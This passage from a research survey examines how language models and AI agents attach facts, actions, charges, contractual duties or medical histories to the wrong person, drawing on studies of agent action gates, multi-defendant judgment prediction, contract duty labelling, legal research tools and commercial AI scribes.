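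Training in reasoning helps somewhat. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) compared six open models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, mostly mathematics, code and logic. Across six datasets, accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms, so a model that scored 40% would reach about 52%. But on passages with two people, most of the improved models were only slightly better than guessing.

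Part of the gain came from learning to follow instructions, because most of the original models had not been trained to do this. The one that had, Llama-3.3-70B, gained less and got worse on two of the three pronoun-filling datasets. Models also scored 20 percentage points lower on average when filling in a pronoun than when saying whom a pronoun refers to. Filling one in takes more steps, since the model has to learn who uses which pronoun, work out whom the gap refers to and produce the right form. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

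### An action gate for agents

When a model only writes text, a reader can still catch a misread name. An agent may already have sent the email. In the experiment by Babu and Indukuri, agents often used the right tool on the wrong target. The study calls this an entity binding failure and defines it for an action a as:

failure(a) = 1 if t(a) = t* and ê(a) ≠ e*, and 0 otherwise

Here t(a) is the tool the agent used and t* is the right tool, while ê(a) is the entity the agent acted on and e* is the one the user meant. Emailing the wrong Alex is a binding failure. Deleting a meeting the user wanted to move is a different error, because the agent used the wrong tool. An action that involves several entities, such as a recipient and an attachment, is a binding failure if any of them is wrong.

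The proposed remedy is a gate between choosing an action and carrying it out:

1. List the entities that the tool needs. An email must have a recipient and may have an attachment.
2. For each mention in the request, collect all the plausible candidates.
3. Score each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well it fits.
4. Accept the best candidate only if its score exceeds a threshold τ and its lead over the second-best exceeds a margin δ.
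5. Record the evidence for the choice.
6. Act if every required entity has passed. Otherwise, ask a question that names the candidates, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success.

With an invented threshold of 0.7 and margin of 0.2, the gate would work like this:

| Score for Alex Chen | Score for Alex Kumar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | Email Alex Chen |
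| 0.90 | 0.85 | Ask, because the lead is too small |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | Ask, because the best score is too low |

The margin matters because a high-scoring candidate can still be the wrong one when another fits almost as well. In the experiment, the researchers prompted the models to compare the candidates and to act only when one had enough support. They did not calculate calibrated scores.

The five models were Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two of Amazon's Nova models. Each method had 300 runs, one per task and model:

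| Method | Right action | Wrong target | Asked or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 222 | 78 | 0 |
| Show only tools relevant to the request | 225 | 72 | 3 |
| Show only tools needed at the current step | 223 | 77 | 0 |
| Retrieve candidates, then act | 222 | 78 | 0 |
| Confidence gate | 95 | 0 | 205 |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 78 | 0 | 222 |

Giving the agent a list of candidates did not change the number of wrong targets. Having the right Alex on the list helps little if the agent picks the other one, or if the request doesn't make clear which one is meant.

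### What the errors consist of

The tasks were meant to be confusing, and the 78 wrong targets came from only a few kinds of task. The published percentages imply these counts for agents that acted directly:

| Kind of task | Runs | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| The right calendar event depends on time or context | 40 | 40 |
| The request has no determinable answer | 25 | 25 |
| People share a name, or a name appears in several systems | 65 | 13 |
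| All others, including near-duplicates and similar accounts | 170 | 0 |

In 25 of the runs, the request had no determinable answer. One asked the agent to delete an old launch plan when there were several, and nobody could have known which one the user meant. The study's definition does not fit these cases because there is no e* to compare with, so the researchers counted any action as unsafe. The agents that acted directly had been told to choose a target, so the rules almost guaranteed that they would fail. Their errors show that guessing is a bad policy, but they are not misreadings and don't measure how well the models read.

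Of the remaining 275 runs, 53 (19%) acted on the wrong target. Forty of those involved calendar events, typically when an agent rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch event. These 40 failures came from only eight tasks, all of which all five models failed. The models may share a weakness, or the requests may have been less clear than their writers thought. If the calendar tasks are also excluded, the rate falls to 13 in 235, or about 6%.

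The gates' perfect record needs similar care, because an agent that asked about everything would also never hit the wrong target. Agents with the confidence gate did not act in 205 runs, although 180 of these had a determinable answer. They completed 95 runs, while agents that acted directly got 222 right, so the gate must have stopped at least 127 actions that would have been correct.

The study nevertheless reports that neither gate produced unnecessary questions. It counts a question as unnecessary only if the request had a single plausible target. Asking which of two document versions to edit does not count as unnecessary, even though agents that acted directly never chose the wrong version.

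Whether such a gate is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The confidence gate replaced 78 wrong actions with 205 questions. If every question leads to the right action, the gate is worthwhile when a wrong action is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a question. Deleting the wrong file or emailing the wrong customer probably meets that threshold, but opening the wrong document to read it probably doesn't. A gate that asked only before risky actions would avoid many of the interruptions. Babu and Indukuri did not test whether an agent with permission to ask but no gate would do as well.

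### When asking helps

When a request is truly ambiguous, an agent can resolve it reliably only by asking, and agents do not always realize they need to ask. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested models on 1,749 examples, some of which lacked a necessary tool or piece of information. Every model except Claude had trouble noticing what was missing. The models did better on incomplete requests when they could get help from a person during the task.

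A question also has to be good enough to settle the matter, and the experiment with the gate did not measure this. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2025) offers a way to test it. In its benchmark, ClarifyBench, a simulated user answers the agent's questions, so researchers can see whether the agent then completes the task.

Asking the user to clarify helps much less when the agent has misread something clear, because the agent has no reason to doubt its reading. One of the agents in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), built on GPT and Codex, had to change the logging of a service called admin-api and then create a task to check the change. It made the change correctly, but when it created the task, it entered the number of the change request as the reference instead of the service's name, and the system rejected the action. The agent's instructions had clearly named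 the service.

In one task from *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, agents had to decide which receipts had enough support and create follow-up requests linked to the right customer's workflow. They got the main answer right in 30 of 32 attempts but completed the whole task in only one. In the failures the researchers inspected, agents had confused the customer's identifier with a draft's, left out updates to the draft, or created follow-ups without the link.

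Both cases involve the wrong kind of identifier, and the first step of the gate could catch some of these errors without asking anyone. If a tool needs a service, a change number should fail the check however confident the agent is. The check would not catch an email to the wrong Alex, because both candidates are people.

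## Legal work: charges, duties and arguments attached to the wrong party

Researchers have tested language models on legal tasks in which each statement must be matched to the right party, including predicting judgments in cases with several defendants, identifying duties in contracts and reporting what courts decided. Most of these tests give one score for the whole answer, which doesn't separate binding errors from mistakes about the law.

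### Cases with several defendants

In legal judgment prediction, a model reads the facts a court found and predicts the charges and the sentence. Much of this research uses Chinese criminal cases, because Chinese courts have published millions of judgments online. If Lund stole a van and Ortiz knowingly sold it, the model has to predict theft for Lund and dealing in stolen goods for Ortiz. A model could identify both charges correctly but assign each to the wrong defendant.

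Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *MultiJustice*, compared cases with one or several defendants and one or several charges. They collected 5,000 cases of each kind, removed the names of the charges from the facts, and fine-tuned five open models. This is how often the models predicted the charges correctly:

| Model | One defendant, one charge | Several defendants, one charge | One defendant, several charges | Several defendants, several charges |
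|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT5 | 75.2% | 68.8% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 78.6% | 77.8% | 44.6% | 29.8% |
| RoBERTa | 81.0% | 75.2% | 47.0% | 30.8% |
| Lawformer | 81.4% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 34.8% |
| InternLM2 | 84.6% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 56.2% |

Adding defendants lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points when there was only one charge, and by 15 to 24 points when there were several. InternLM2, the strongest of the five models, lost 3 points with one charge and 24 with several.

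Binding errors would produce this pattern, because confusing the defendants can lower the score only when their charges differ. If a case has only one charge, a model that confuses the defendants will still give each of them the right one.

But the cases with several defendants and several charges also had the longest descriptions of the facts and cited the most articles of law. The law in these cases is also harder, since a court may have to decide whether someone who helped with one crime is guilty of another. Some errors were probably omissions. In the hardest group, 84% of the charges InternLM2 predicted were right, but it found only 78% of those it should have. A swap between two defendants gives each a wrong charge in place of a right one, so swaps alone would not explain the gap.

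Scores were sometimes higher with more defendants. When Wang and colleagues gave InternLM2 a similar case as an example instead of fine-tuning it, the model got 69% right on cases with several defendants and one charge, compared with 62% on cases with one defendant and one charge.

Confusion between defendants is easier to detect in sentences than in charges, because people convicted of the same crime often receive different sentences. *Multi-Defendant Legal Judgment Prediction via Hierarchical Reasoning* (Lyu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiLJP, a dataset of 23,717 cases with an average of 3.4 defendants. Charges differed between defendants in 26.8% of the cases, and sentences differed in 88.5%.

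A model can therefore predict charges well without identifying who did what. Suppose every case had two defendants, and a model correctly predicted the charges the court imposed in each case but assigned them to the defendants at random. It would be correct for both defendants in the 73.2% of cases where their charges were the same, and for half the defendants, on average, in the rest. Its accuracy would be 73.2% + 13.4% = 86.6%.

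Defendants in the same case often receive different sentences because of personal circumstances, such as a confession, a criminal record or a minor role in the crime. Lyu and colleagues calculated that a judge who knew these circumstances could tell apart 96% of the defendants with different sentences. They trained a model to work out each defendant's role and circumstances before predicting the charges and sentence, and it outperformed the models that predicted the judgment directly.

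### Reasoning models on the same task

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, without fine-tuning them. The test used 300 cases with one defendant, 300 from MultiLJP and 300 from CMDL, another dataset with several defendants per case. The charge scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted charges that were right with the share of correct charges the model found. The sentence scores are the share of defendants whose sentence the model got right, with more weight on cases with more defendants.

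| Model | Charges: one defendant | Charges: CMDL | Charges: MultiLJP | Sentences: one defendant | Sentences: CMDL | Sentences: MultiLJP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 85% | 52% | 34% | 35% |
| o1-preview | 94% | 91% | 84% | 48% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 88% | 82% | 51% | 31% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 85% | 37% | 28% | 23% |

When there were several defendants, scores fell by 3 to 12 points for charges and by 10 to 22 points for sentences. The best charge score on MultiLJP is close to the 86.6% that a model could get by guessing who committed which crime. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the F1 score gives partial credit and half the cases have more than two defendants. Still, a score in that range is weak evidence that a model distinguished between the defendants.

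Sentence accuracy may have dropped more because models mixed up the defendants' circumstances, or because these cases were harder. The cases with one defendant also came from a different dataset.

Yu and colleagues examined 30 of R1's wrong sentences from each dataset and sorted them into those that were too long and those that were too short. If R1 had swapped a ringleader's and an accomplice's sentences, the ringleader's would count as too short and the accomplice's as too long, with no sign that the two had been swapped. The researchers traced the errors to several causes, including outdated law, poorly chosen precedents, and reasoning that exaggerated or left out a sentencing factor. R1 could have left out Lund's confession because it had attributed the confession to Ortiz, but none of their examples shows this.

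### Newer models and orders to pay

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, tested newer models on a larger task. Each model read the opening, the parties' positions and the facts from a real Chinese judgment, then wrote the court's reasoning and its orders. The 3,462 judgments came from civil, criminal and administrative cases. The researchers scored charges, fines and prison terms separately for each defendant, and payments for each party that had to pay. Scores run from 0 to 1:

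| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Best of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Prison term or other main penalty | 0.748 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Fine | 0.574 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Payment in civil cases | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Payment in administrative cases | 0.429 | 0.441 | 0.441 |

Eight of the nine models scored at least 0.96 on charges. The task was easier than in *MultiJustice* because the parties' positions can include the charges the prosecutor brought. A model then has less law to work out and mainly needs to match each charge to its defendant. The high scores suggest that these models usually do so, but the main results do not separate cases with one defendant from those with several.

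The scores for money are less informative about binding. Hu and colleagues score a predicted amount a against the correct amount b as:

score = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)

Suppose a court orders Vega to pay 100,000 yuan and Ortiz to pay 80,000. A model that swaps the amounts is wrong about both parties, yet each amount scores 1 − 20,000/100,000 = 0.8, which is higher than the best model's average for civil payments. If Ortiz owed only 10,000 yuan, the same swap would score 0.1. The score measures how close the amounts are but does not distinguish a swap from a small miscalculation.

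When a court holds several parties jointly liable for a debt, the creditor can usually demand the full amount from any one of them. *LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists "improper joint liability determination" among eight types of reasoning error that legal experts helped identify. Its system checks each step of a model's reasoning. When it finds this error, it retrieves the relevant law, has a model map how the parties are related and what each one did, and checks the liability against the facts.

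Removing this correction lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 79.8% on Hong Kong cases and from 77.0% to 76.8% on Chinese criminal cases. Removing the correction for misapplied legal principles lowered it by about 3 points on each. Accuracy here meant predicting whether the court would accept or reject the claim, and a model can get that right while making the wrong defendant pay. The small effect of removing the first correction therefore does not show that models rarely hold the wrong party liable. The category also covers purely legal mistakes, such as wrongly holding Ortiz jointly liable for Lund's accident.

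### A control for confused defendants

To show that a lower score comes from binding errors, researchers would have to change who did what and keep the length of the case and the law the same. Several versions of one case could separate the causes:

| Version of the case | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The same facts with the two defendants' names exchanged throughout | The charges and sentences should change places too. If they stay with the same names, the model is not following who did what. |
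| One defendant, with neutral text added to match the length | If accuracy falls as far as it does with two defendants, length is probably the cause. |
| The full case plus a list of the charges the court imposed | If the model still gives them to the wrong people, it did not fail because it could not name the crimes. |
| The full case with a plain question about who did each act | A wrong answer here is a factual error, since the question needs no law. |

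The researchers could also check whether each wrong answer would have been right for a co-defendant. Some matches will be coincidences, because people convicted of the same robbery often get similar sentences. Matches would therefore be evidence of a binding failure only if they were more common than matches with defendants from other, similar cases.

The main results of *MultiJustice*, *ChJGBench* and the comparison by Yu and colleagues include no such control. Ravulapalli and colleagues' lists of obligations have one, but the lists are much simpler than a criminal case, and the models tested were fairly small.

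### Who owes a duty and who benefits from it

A contractual duty usually has a bearer, who must perform it, and a beneficiary, who is entitled to the performance. Suppose Vega, the lessor, owns a van and rents it to Ortiz, the lessee. If the lease provides that "Lessee shall pay the rent to Lessor", Ortiz bears the duty and Vega benefits from it.

A model can therefore name both parties and the duty and still be wrong. It could reverse the parties and write that Vega must pay Ortiz. It could name the right payer but the wrong recipient, for example by writing that Ortiz must pay the insurer. It could also address the wrong reader, for example by writing "You must pay the rent" to Vega when Ortiz is the one who owes it.

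Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, built a dataset called LexDeMod around this difference. Workers read sentences from 23 leases and labelled what each one meant for a named party. The same sentence can have different labels for each side:

| Sentence | For the lessee | For the lessor |
|---|---|---|
| Lessee shall pay the rent to Lessor | Obligation | Entitlement |
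| Lessor shall have no obligation to repair the van | No entitlement | No obligation |
| Lessee may use the parking space | Permission | None |

The sixth label, not shown here, is prohibition. The word "shall" made up 45% of the expressions workers marked, and it could signal an obligation, an entitlement or the absence of either. A model that treated every "shall" as a duty of the party in question would often confuse the bearer with the beneficiary.

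The models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa with at most a few hundred million parameters. RoBERTa-large, the best of them on most measures, gave the full correct set of labels for 76.7% of the test items. When Sancheti and colleagues trained it without specifying which party each item was about, accuracy fell to 49.5%.

Part of that drop was unavoidable, because a sentence that names both parties appears twice in the data, often with different correct labels. A model that is not told which party the question is about has to give the same answer both times, so when the labels differ it gets at least one wrong. The drop confirms that the right answer depends on the party, but it does not show that the full model identified the bearer from the sentence.

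The model could also have learned what tenants and landlords usually do. In these leases, tenants had more obligations and prohibitions, while landlords had more entitlements and permissions. Tests on other contracts suggest that the model did rely on this pattern. On sentences from employment contracts, where the parties are usually an employer and an employee, the same model was right only 48.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a set of hand-written rules.

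The researchers then trained the model on the same leases with the parties' names replaced by placeholders, which varied at random between sentences but stayed the same within each one. The model could no longer learn that "tenant" usually goes with an obligation and had to use the sentence itself. Accuracy on employment contracts rose to 64.7%. It fell slightly, from 73.2% to 70.4%, on rental agreements, where knowing what tenants usually owe still helped.

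A model that guesses who owes what from the usual duties of lessors and lessees will be right about a standard lease but wrong about a negotiated one in which, for example, the lessor has agreed to pay for repairs. This is a problem for readers who use a model to find unusual terms, because those are the terms it guesses wrong.

### Newer tests on contracts

Current models also make many mistakes about contractual duties. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) sorts errors on 510 contracts by type of claim. Every model tested was wrong on about 65% to 74% of its claims about numbers and obligations, but on 29% to 35% of those about dates and periods. GPT-5.2 had the lowest error rate on obligations, at 64.8%.

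The study attributes the difference partly to how many details of an obligation a model can get wrong. A date is usually one value that a model can copy, whereas an obligation comes with conditions, exceptions and limits, and an answer that omits any of them can be wrong even if it names the right party. The error rates by type of claim therefore do not show how often the model named the wrong party, whether that party was a neighbour in the list, or whether an amendment had replaced the duty.

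Models sometimes name the wrong party because they were not given the text that identifies the right one. Contracts give familiar words special meanings, and a system that searches a long contract may pass the model only a few passages, leaving out a definition it needs. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash on multiple-choice questions in this situation. The models answered some contract questions wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

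Suppose page 2 of a lease defines "the Responsible Party" as Vega, and page 40 requires the Responsible Party to repair the van. A model that sees only page 40 may reasonably guess that Ortiz, who uses the van, has to repair it. This looks like a binding error, but the model never saw the definition, so supplying page 2 would help and better binding would not.

Asking the model again may not reveal the problem either. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* calls an error stable when a model gives the same wrong answer each time, and a reader could easily mistake that consistency for reliability.

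### A litigant's argument reported as the court's ruling

A court opinion contains statements from many sources. Before giving its own ruling, called the holding, a court may describe what each side argued, what a lower court decided and what judges held in earlier cases. A lawyer who cites the opinion needs to know which statements are the court's own.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested whether commercial legal research tools could report the law accurately. Between March and May 2024, they put more than 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three tools retrieve documents, then have a language model write an answer from them.

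The researchers found that the tools sometimes failed to distinguish between "legal actors", such as a litigant and the court. They give two examples from Westlaw. Three more of their Westlaw examples, which they discuss as misread holdings or confusion between courts, also assign a decision to the wrong court:

| Case | What the tool presented as the court's position | Whose position it was |
|---|---|---|
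| Bragg v. Linden Research | Users have full intellectual property protection for what they create in the game Second Life | The defendant had announced this policy, and the court was describing it |
| United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock | A section of the US Code is unconstitutional | The defendant argued this, and the court rejected it |
| Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington | Using the interest on clients' pooled funds for charity automatically counts as taking their property | A panel of the same court held this, and the full court overruled it |
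| Chizmar v. Mackie | People without a physical injury should not recover losses for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis | The trial court held this, and the Supreme Court of Alaska reversed it |
| Doo v. Packwood | A ban on running a grocery store in a building was potentially unenforceable | The trial court held this, and the appeal court reversed it |

In four of the five cases, the court had rejected the position that the answer attributed to it. These errors are hard to spot because the case exists, the citation is correct and the opinion does discuss the point. A lawyer has to read enough of the opinion to see who took the position and how the court ruled on it.

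Two causes seem plausible. An opinion may introduce an argument with "the defendant contends" and then develop it for several sentences without repeating the phrase, so the model has to keep track of whose argument it is. Steele and colleagues' finding that small models store beliefs and facts in the same way suggests how this could fail. Alternatively, the tool may retrieve only the later sentences, which don't identify whose argument it is. Magesh and colleagues could not inspect the internals of these commercial products, so their examples do not show which cause was responsible.

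The five cases don't show how common the error was, because they come from a list of ten that the researchers chose to illustrate Westlaw's mistakes. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of answers contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Westlaw had the highest rate, but its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. These rates include other failures, such as invented rules, and describe the products as they were in spring 2024.

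In a separate task in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, a model reads a plaintiff's argument and picks the defence argument that answers it from five options. R1 scored 58% and o1-preview 67%, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers examined 30 of R1's wrong answers, and in 93% of them the chosen reply was about a different subject from the plaintiff's argument. All five options came from the defence, so R1 had mismatched the arguments but had not credited one to the wrong side.

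### Party confusion in legal agents

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests legal agents, which search for laws and cases over several steps before answering, and gives party errors their own category. "Party confusion" covers mixing up who the parties are, their positions in the case, or their rights and duties. Examples include reversing Party A and Party B and treating a representative as the person represented. A separate category for memory errors includes misremembering a party's name from earlier in the conversation, so party errors can fall under either category.

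The test used 3,414 questions on Chinese law and 18 combinations of models and agent designs. Between 89% and 99% of runs contained at least one error of some kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, and GPT-5.4 ranged from 91% to 92%.

These results do not mean legal tools have become less reliable since 2024. For questions with a fixed answer, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had got wrong in all four attempts. They also counted errors anywhere in an agent's work, including its reasoning, and sorted them into 27 categories. The headline rates combine party confusion with other errors.

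Their results do show why checking only the final answer can miss such errors. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of correct answers came from runs with at least one error about the law or its application to the facts. An agent could reverse the parties in its reasoning and still choose the right option, perhaps because both readings lead to it. The error would matter if a lawyer copied the reasoning into a letter.

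### The case of Martin Bernklau

Models can also attach crimes to the wrong person without being given a legal document. In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered trials for years, asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot about himself. According to the German broadcaster SWR and Australia's ABC, it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler who preyed on the bereaved. The chatbot had attributed crimes to him from the trials he had reported on.

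Bernklau's name appeared with many accounts of crimes because he had reported on them. A model trained on such articles could learn to associate his name with the crimes without learning that he was the reporter. Copilot can also search the web, so the association may instead have come from pages it retrieved when he asked. It is unclear from the news reports which happened.

Either way, the error differs from a mistake about a contract that a user has supplied. If Copilot retrieved an article and mistook its author for the defendant, it made a binding error about that article. If the association came from training, the model had no passage setting out who had done what. The error would then be closer to Chiang and Lee's "Dick Hanley" biography, which combined facts about different people with the same name. A lawyer can check a claim about Ortiz's duties against the lease, but someone who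 asks a chatbot about a stranger may have no document that shows who committed the crimes.

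## Clinical notes: symptoms and histories attached to the wrong person

In a medical consultation, people say "I", "she" and "my mum's mum", interrupt each other and often leave the listener to work out whose illness they mean. An AI scribe has to turn this conversation into a note that attributes every symptom, illness and drug to the right person.

A typical scribe records the consultation, transcribes it and labels each sentence with its speaker. A language model then writes the note, with separate sections for the current complaint, past illnesses, family history, examination and treatment plan. The clinician is supposed to check the note before signing it. Other clinicians who read it later may have no other account of what people said.

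### One conversation, three ways to go wrong

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about headaches and brings her adult daughter. When the doctor asks about cancer in the family, the patient replies, "My mum's mum had breast cancer. Mum nursed her until she died." The daughter adds that she has been feeling dizzy herself.

The headaches belong to the patient, the breast cancer to her maternal grandmother and the dizziness to her daughter. A scribe could get this wrong at three points:

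| Step | Mistake | Line in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Telling voices apart | The software labels the daughter's sentence as the patient's | Patient reports dizziness |
| Understanding whose history it is | The model takes "she died" to mean the patient's mother | Mother deceased |
| Writing the note | The model has linked the cancer to the grandmother but enters it under the mother | Family history: breast cancer (mother) |

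Better speaker recognition would prevent the error about dizziness but not the errors about the patient's mother. Misreading "she" is the same problem as linking a pronoun to the wrong party in a contract.

A wrong speaker label can also shift a family history by a generation. If a patient's daughter says, "My nan had a stroke", she means the patient's mother or mother-in-law. If the software labels the sentence as the patient's, it appears to refer to the patient's grandmother, even though every word is transcribed correctly.

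### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. They used 57 recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated US consultations and 40 consultations they had written. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation and the others wrote one. A and B produced no notes for one consultation, so there were 565 notes in total. Most of the notes date from August 2026.

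Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors in the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each one, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed.

After this review, 618 findings remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Different passes often reported the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

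Errors appeared in 21% of Scribe A's notes, 40% of B's and 42% of C's. These rates cannot be used to rank the products, partly because A received a written transcript while B and C received audio.

Several groups of findings involve confusion about people:

| Finding | Number | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A, B and C |
| History written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | B and C |
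| Family history given to the wrong relative | 18 | 1 | C |
| Unmeasured or wrong values entered as vital signs | 13 | 4 | B and C |

### Eighteen findings from one note

All 18 findings about relatives come from a single note, because they concern one consultation and Scribe C wrote only one note per consultation. One finding was that the patient's maternal grandmother had breast cancer, but the note listed the cancer under the patient's mother.

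That entry contradicted the history section of the same note. Scribe C therefore probably interpreted the sentence correctly and made the mistake while writing, as in the last row of the worked example. Or it may have worked out each section separately and misinterpreted the sentence for only one of them.

The 18 findings do not establish a rate for this kind of error. Some of them may report the same mistake, and a scribe has more chances to confuse relatives when a patient describes many who are ill. Dividing one note by 565 would not give a useful rate either, because a scribe can confuse relatives only when someone mentions them.

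Other notes also had facts attached to the wrong person or source. One of the twelve passes was specifically for this kind of error, and 28 of its 135 proposed errors survived review. At most nine of those 28 can be among the 18 findings about relatives, because no group had more than 53% of its findings come from passes for a single kind of error. The remaining 19 or more must come from other notes, since no note had more than 18 findings in total.

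Fox and colleagues also describe errors about who observed or did something. In telephone consultations, where the doctor could not examine the patient, Scribes B and C recorded the patient's account as examination findings. One note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home as a clinical measurement, and also changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C. In another consultation, the doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and Scribe C recorded that the current doctor had discussed them.

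These errors are partly inventions, because there was no examination and no advice. But they also attribute someone else's information to the doctor, such as the patient's description of a rash. This matters because later readers usually give more weight to what a doctor saw than to what a patient reported by telephone. All 42 findings about invented examinations received the most serious of three grades, for errors that could plausibly change treatment or affect safety.

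### Invented names and sexes

The 93 findings about names and sexes represent about 49 distinct errors. One patient introduced himself as John Smith, and Scribe C described him as "a 32-year-old woman". When another patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C gave the name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned.

The name Gemzar was invented, not taken from another person, so this was not a binding error. A scribe could avoid this mistake by taking the name from the patient's record, which none of the three scribes had, or by leaving the field blank. Excluding these 93 findings lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 27.3%.

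An invented sex could still lead to a binding error later. If John Smith had come with his wife, a note that called him "she" would leave readers unsure which of them had a particular symptom.

A scribe connected to patient records could also open the wrong patient's record and mix up two patients entirely. The census could not detect this error because it included no patient records.

### How the review standard changes the count

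The reviewing models followed a strict instruction to reject a proposed error if they could reasonably defend the note or were unsure. To see how much this strictness mattered, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 proposed errors, under a lenient instruction. The model now had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor.

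| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 as tiebreaker (the census method) | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes can therefore have a measured error rate of 28% or 97%, depending only on the instruction. The model also affects the result. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The lenient review kept all 134 errors that the census method had upheld in this sample and added 889 more.

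Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked small samples without knowing which errors the models had upheld. They agreed with 32 of the 33 upheld errors. They also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine, which suggests that the census count is low by ordinary clinical standards. But the clinicians may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown, since they rejected only one of the 46 items.

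The strict instruction also changes the mix of errors. The models upheld 20.7% of the proposed errors that attributed something to the wrong person or source, but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. Omissions are easier to defend because a reviewer has to judge whether the missing detail belonged in the note, whereas the transcript shows whether the grandmother or the mother had cancer.

As a result, errors found by the pass that checked for wrong people and sources made up 2.3% of the errors reviewed but 4.5% of those upheld. A more lenient review would uphold more of them, but they would probably make up a smaller share of all upheld errors.

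### Complaints from physicians

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), Dai, Huang and colleagues at the University of California analysed comments that physicians at a large US hospital system submitted through a scribe made by Abridge. The data cover 50,123 real consultations by 470 physicians between June 2024 and October 2025.

Physicians left written comments on 467 of these consultations. The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390 by similar wording. One group of 37 comments (9.5%) concerned misattribution and misidentification. Physicians complained that the scribe had credited statements to the wrong person, confused who was at the appointment, or mixed up the histories of a patient and a caregiver.

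Some comments in the group concerned incorrect diagnoses or invented details rather than binding errors, while other groups included possible binding errors, such as wrong pronouns. The figure of 37 is therefore not an exact count even of complaints about binding errors.

Physicians reported that the scribe attached something to the wrong person in 37 of 50,123 consultations, or about one in 1,355. The actual rate could be higher, because 415 of the 470 physicians never left a written comment. A physician may correct a note that attributes a mother's asthma to her child without reporting the error, or may not notice it.

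The true number could be much higher. If all 37 comments described such errors and physicians reported one error in five, there would have been 185 errors, or 0.4% of consultations. At one in fifty, there would have been 1,850, or 3.7%. These reporting rates are hypothetical, and the comments don't show which is closer to the truth.

The 9.5% is also an unreliable estimate of the share of errors, because a few physicians wrote most of the comments. One sent 151, almost a third of the total. The software also grouped together 67 comments about sleep medicine, and that group seems to exist mainly because of one sleep specialist. When the researchers kept no more than ten comments per physician, the software no longer produced a separate group for misattribution, though this may be because only about 100 comments were left.

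The comments do show that these errors happen in real care, and a separate survey suggests that they happen when several people attend a visit. The survey collected 428 responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some of the physicians reported that scribes confused speakers at such visits.

The census is weak evidence about consultations with more than two speakers, because most of its consultations were between one clinician and one patient. Scribe A, which wrote half the notes, also worked from text and did not have to tell voices apart. Scribes may therefore confuse people more often in children's clinics or dementia care, where a parent or relative does much of the talking.

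### How much these errors matter

Most audits of AI-written notes find that omissions are the most common problem. Fox and colleagues compare three earlier audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Two of the audits also count incorrect statements, which made up 3% to 10% of errors. A fact attached to the wrong relative would normally fall in this category, but errors about the wrong person are probably only part of it, because it also includes wrong doses and dates.

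Omissions make up a much smaller share of errors in the census, at 23%, mainly because its strict review rejected so many omissions. But 15% of its notes had an omission, close to the 18% in another study in which physicians checked their own notes, so the low share of errors does not mean that these scribes omitted less.

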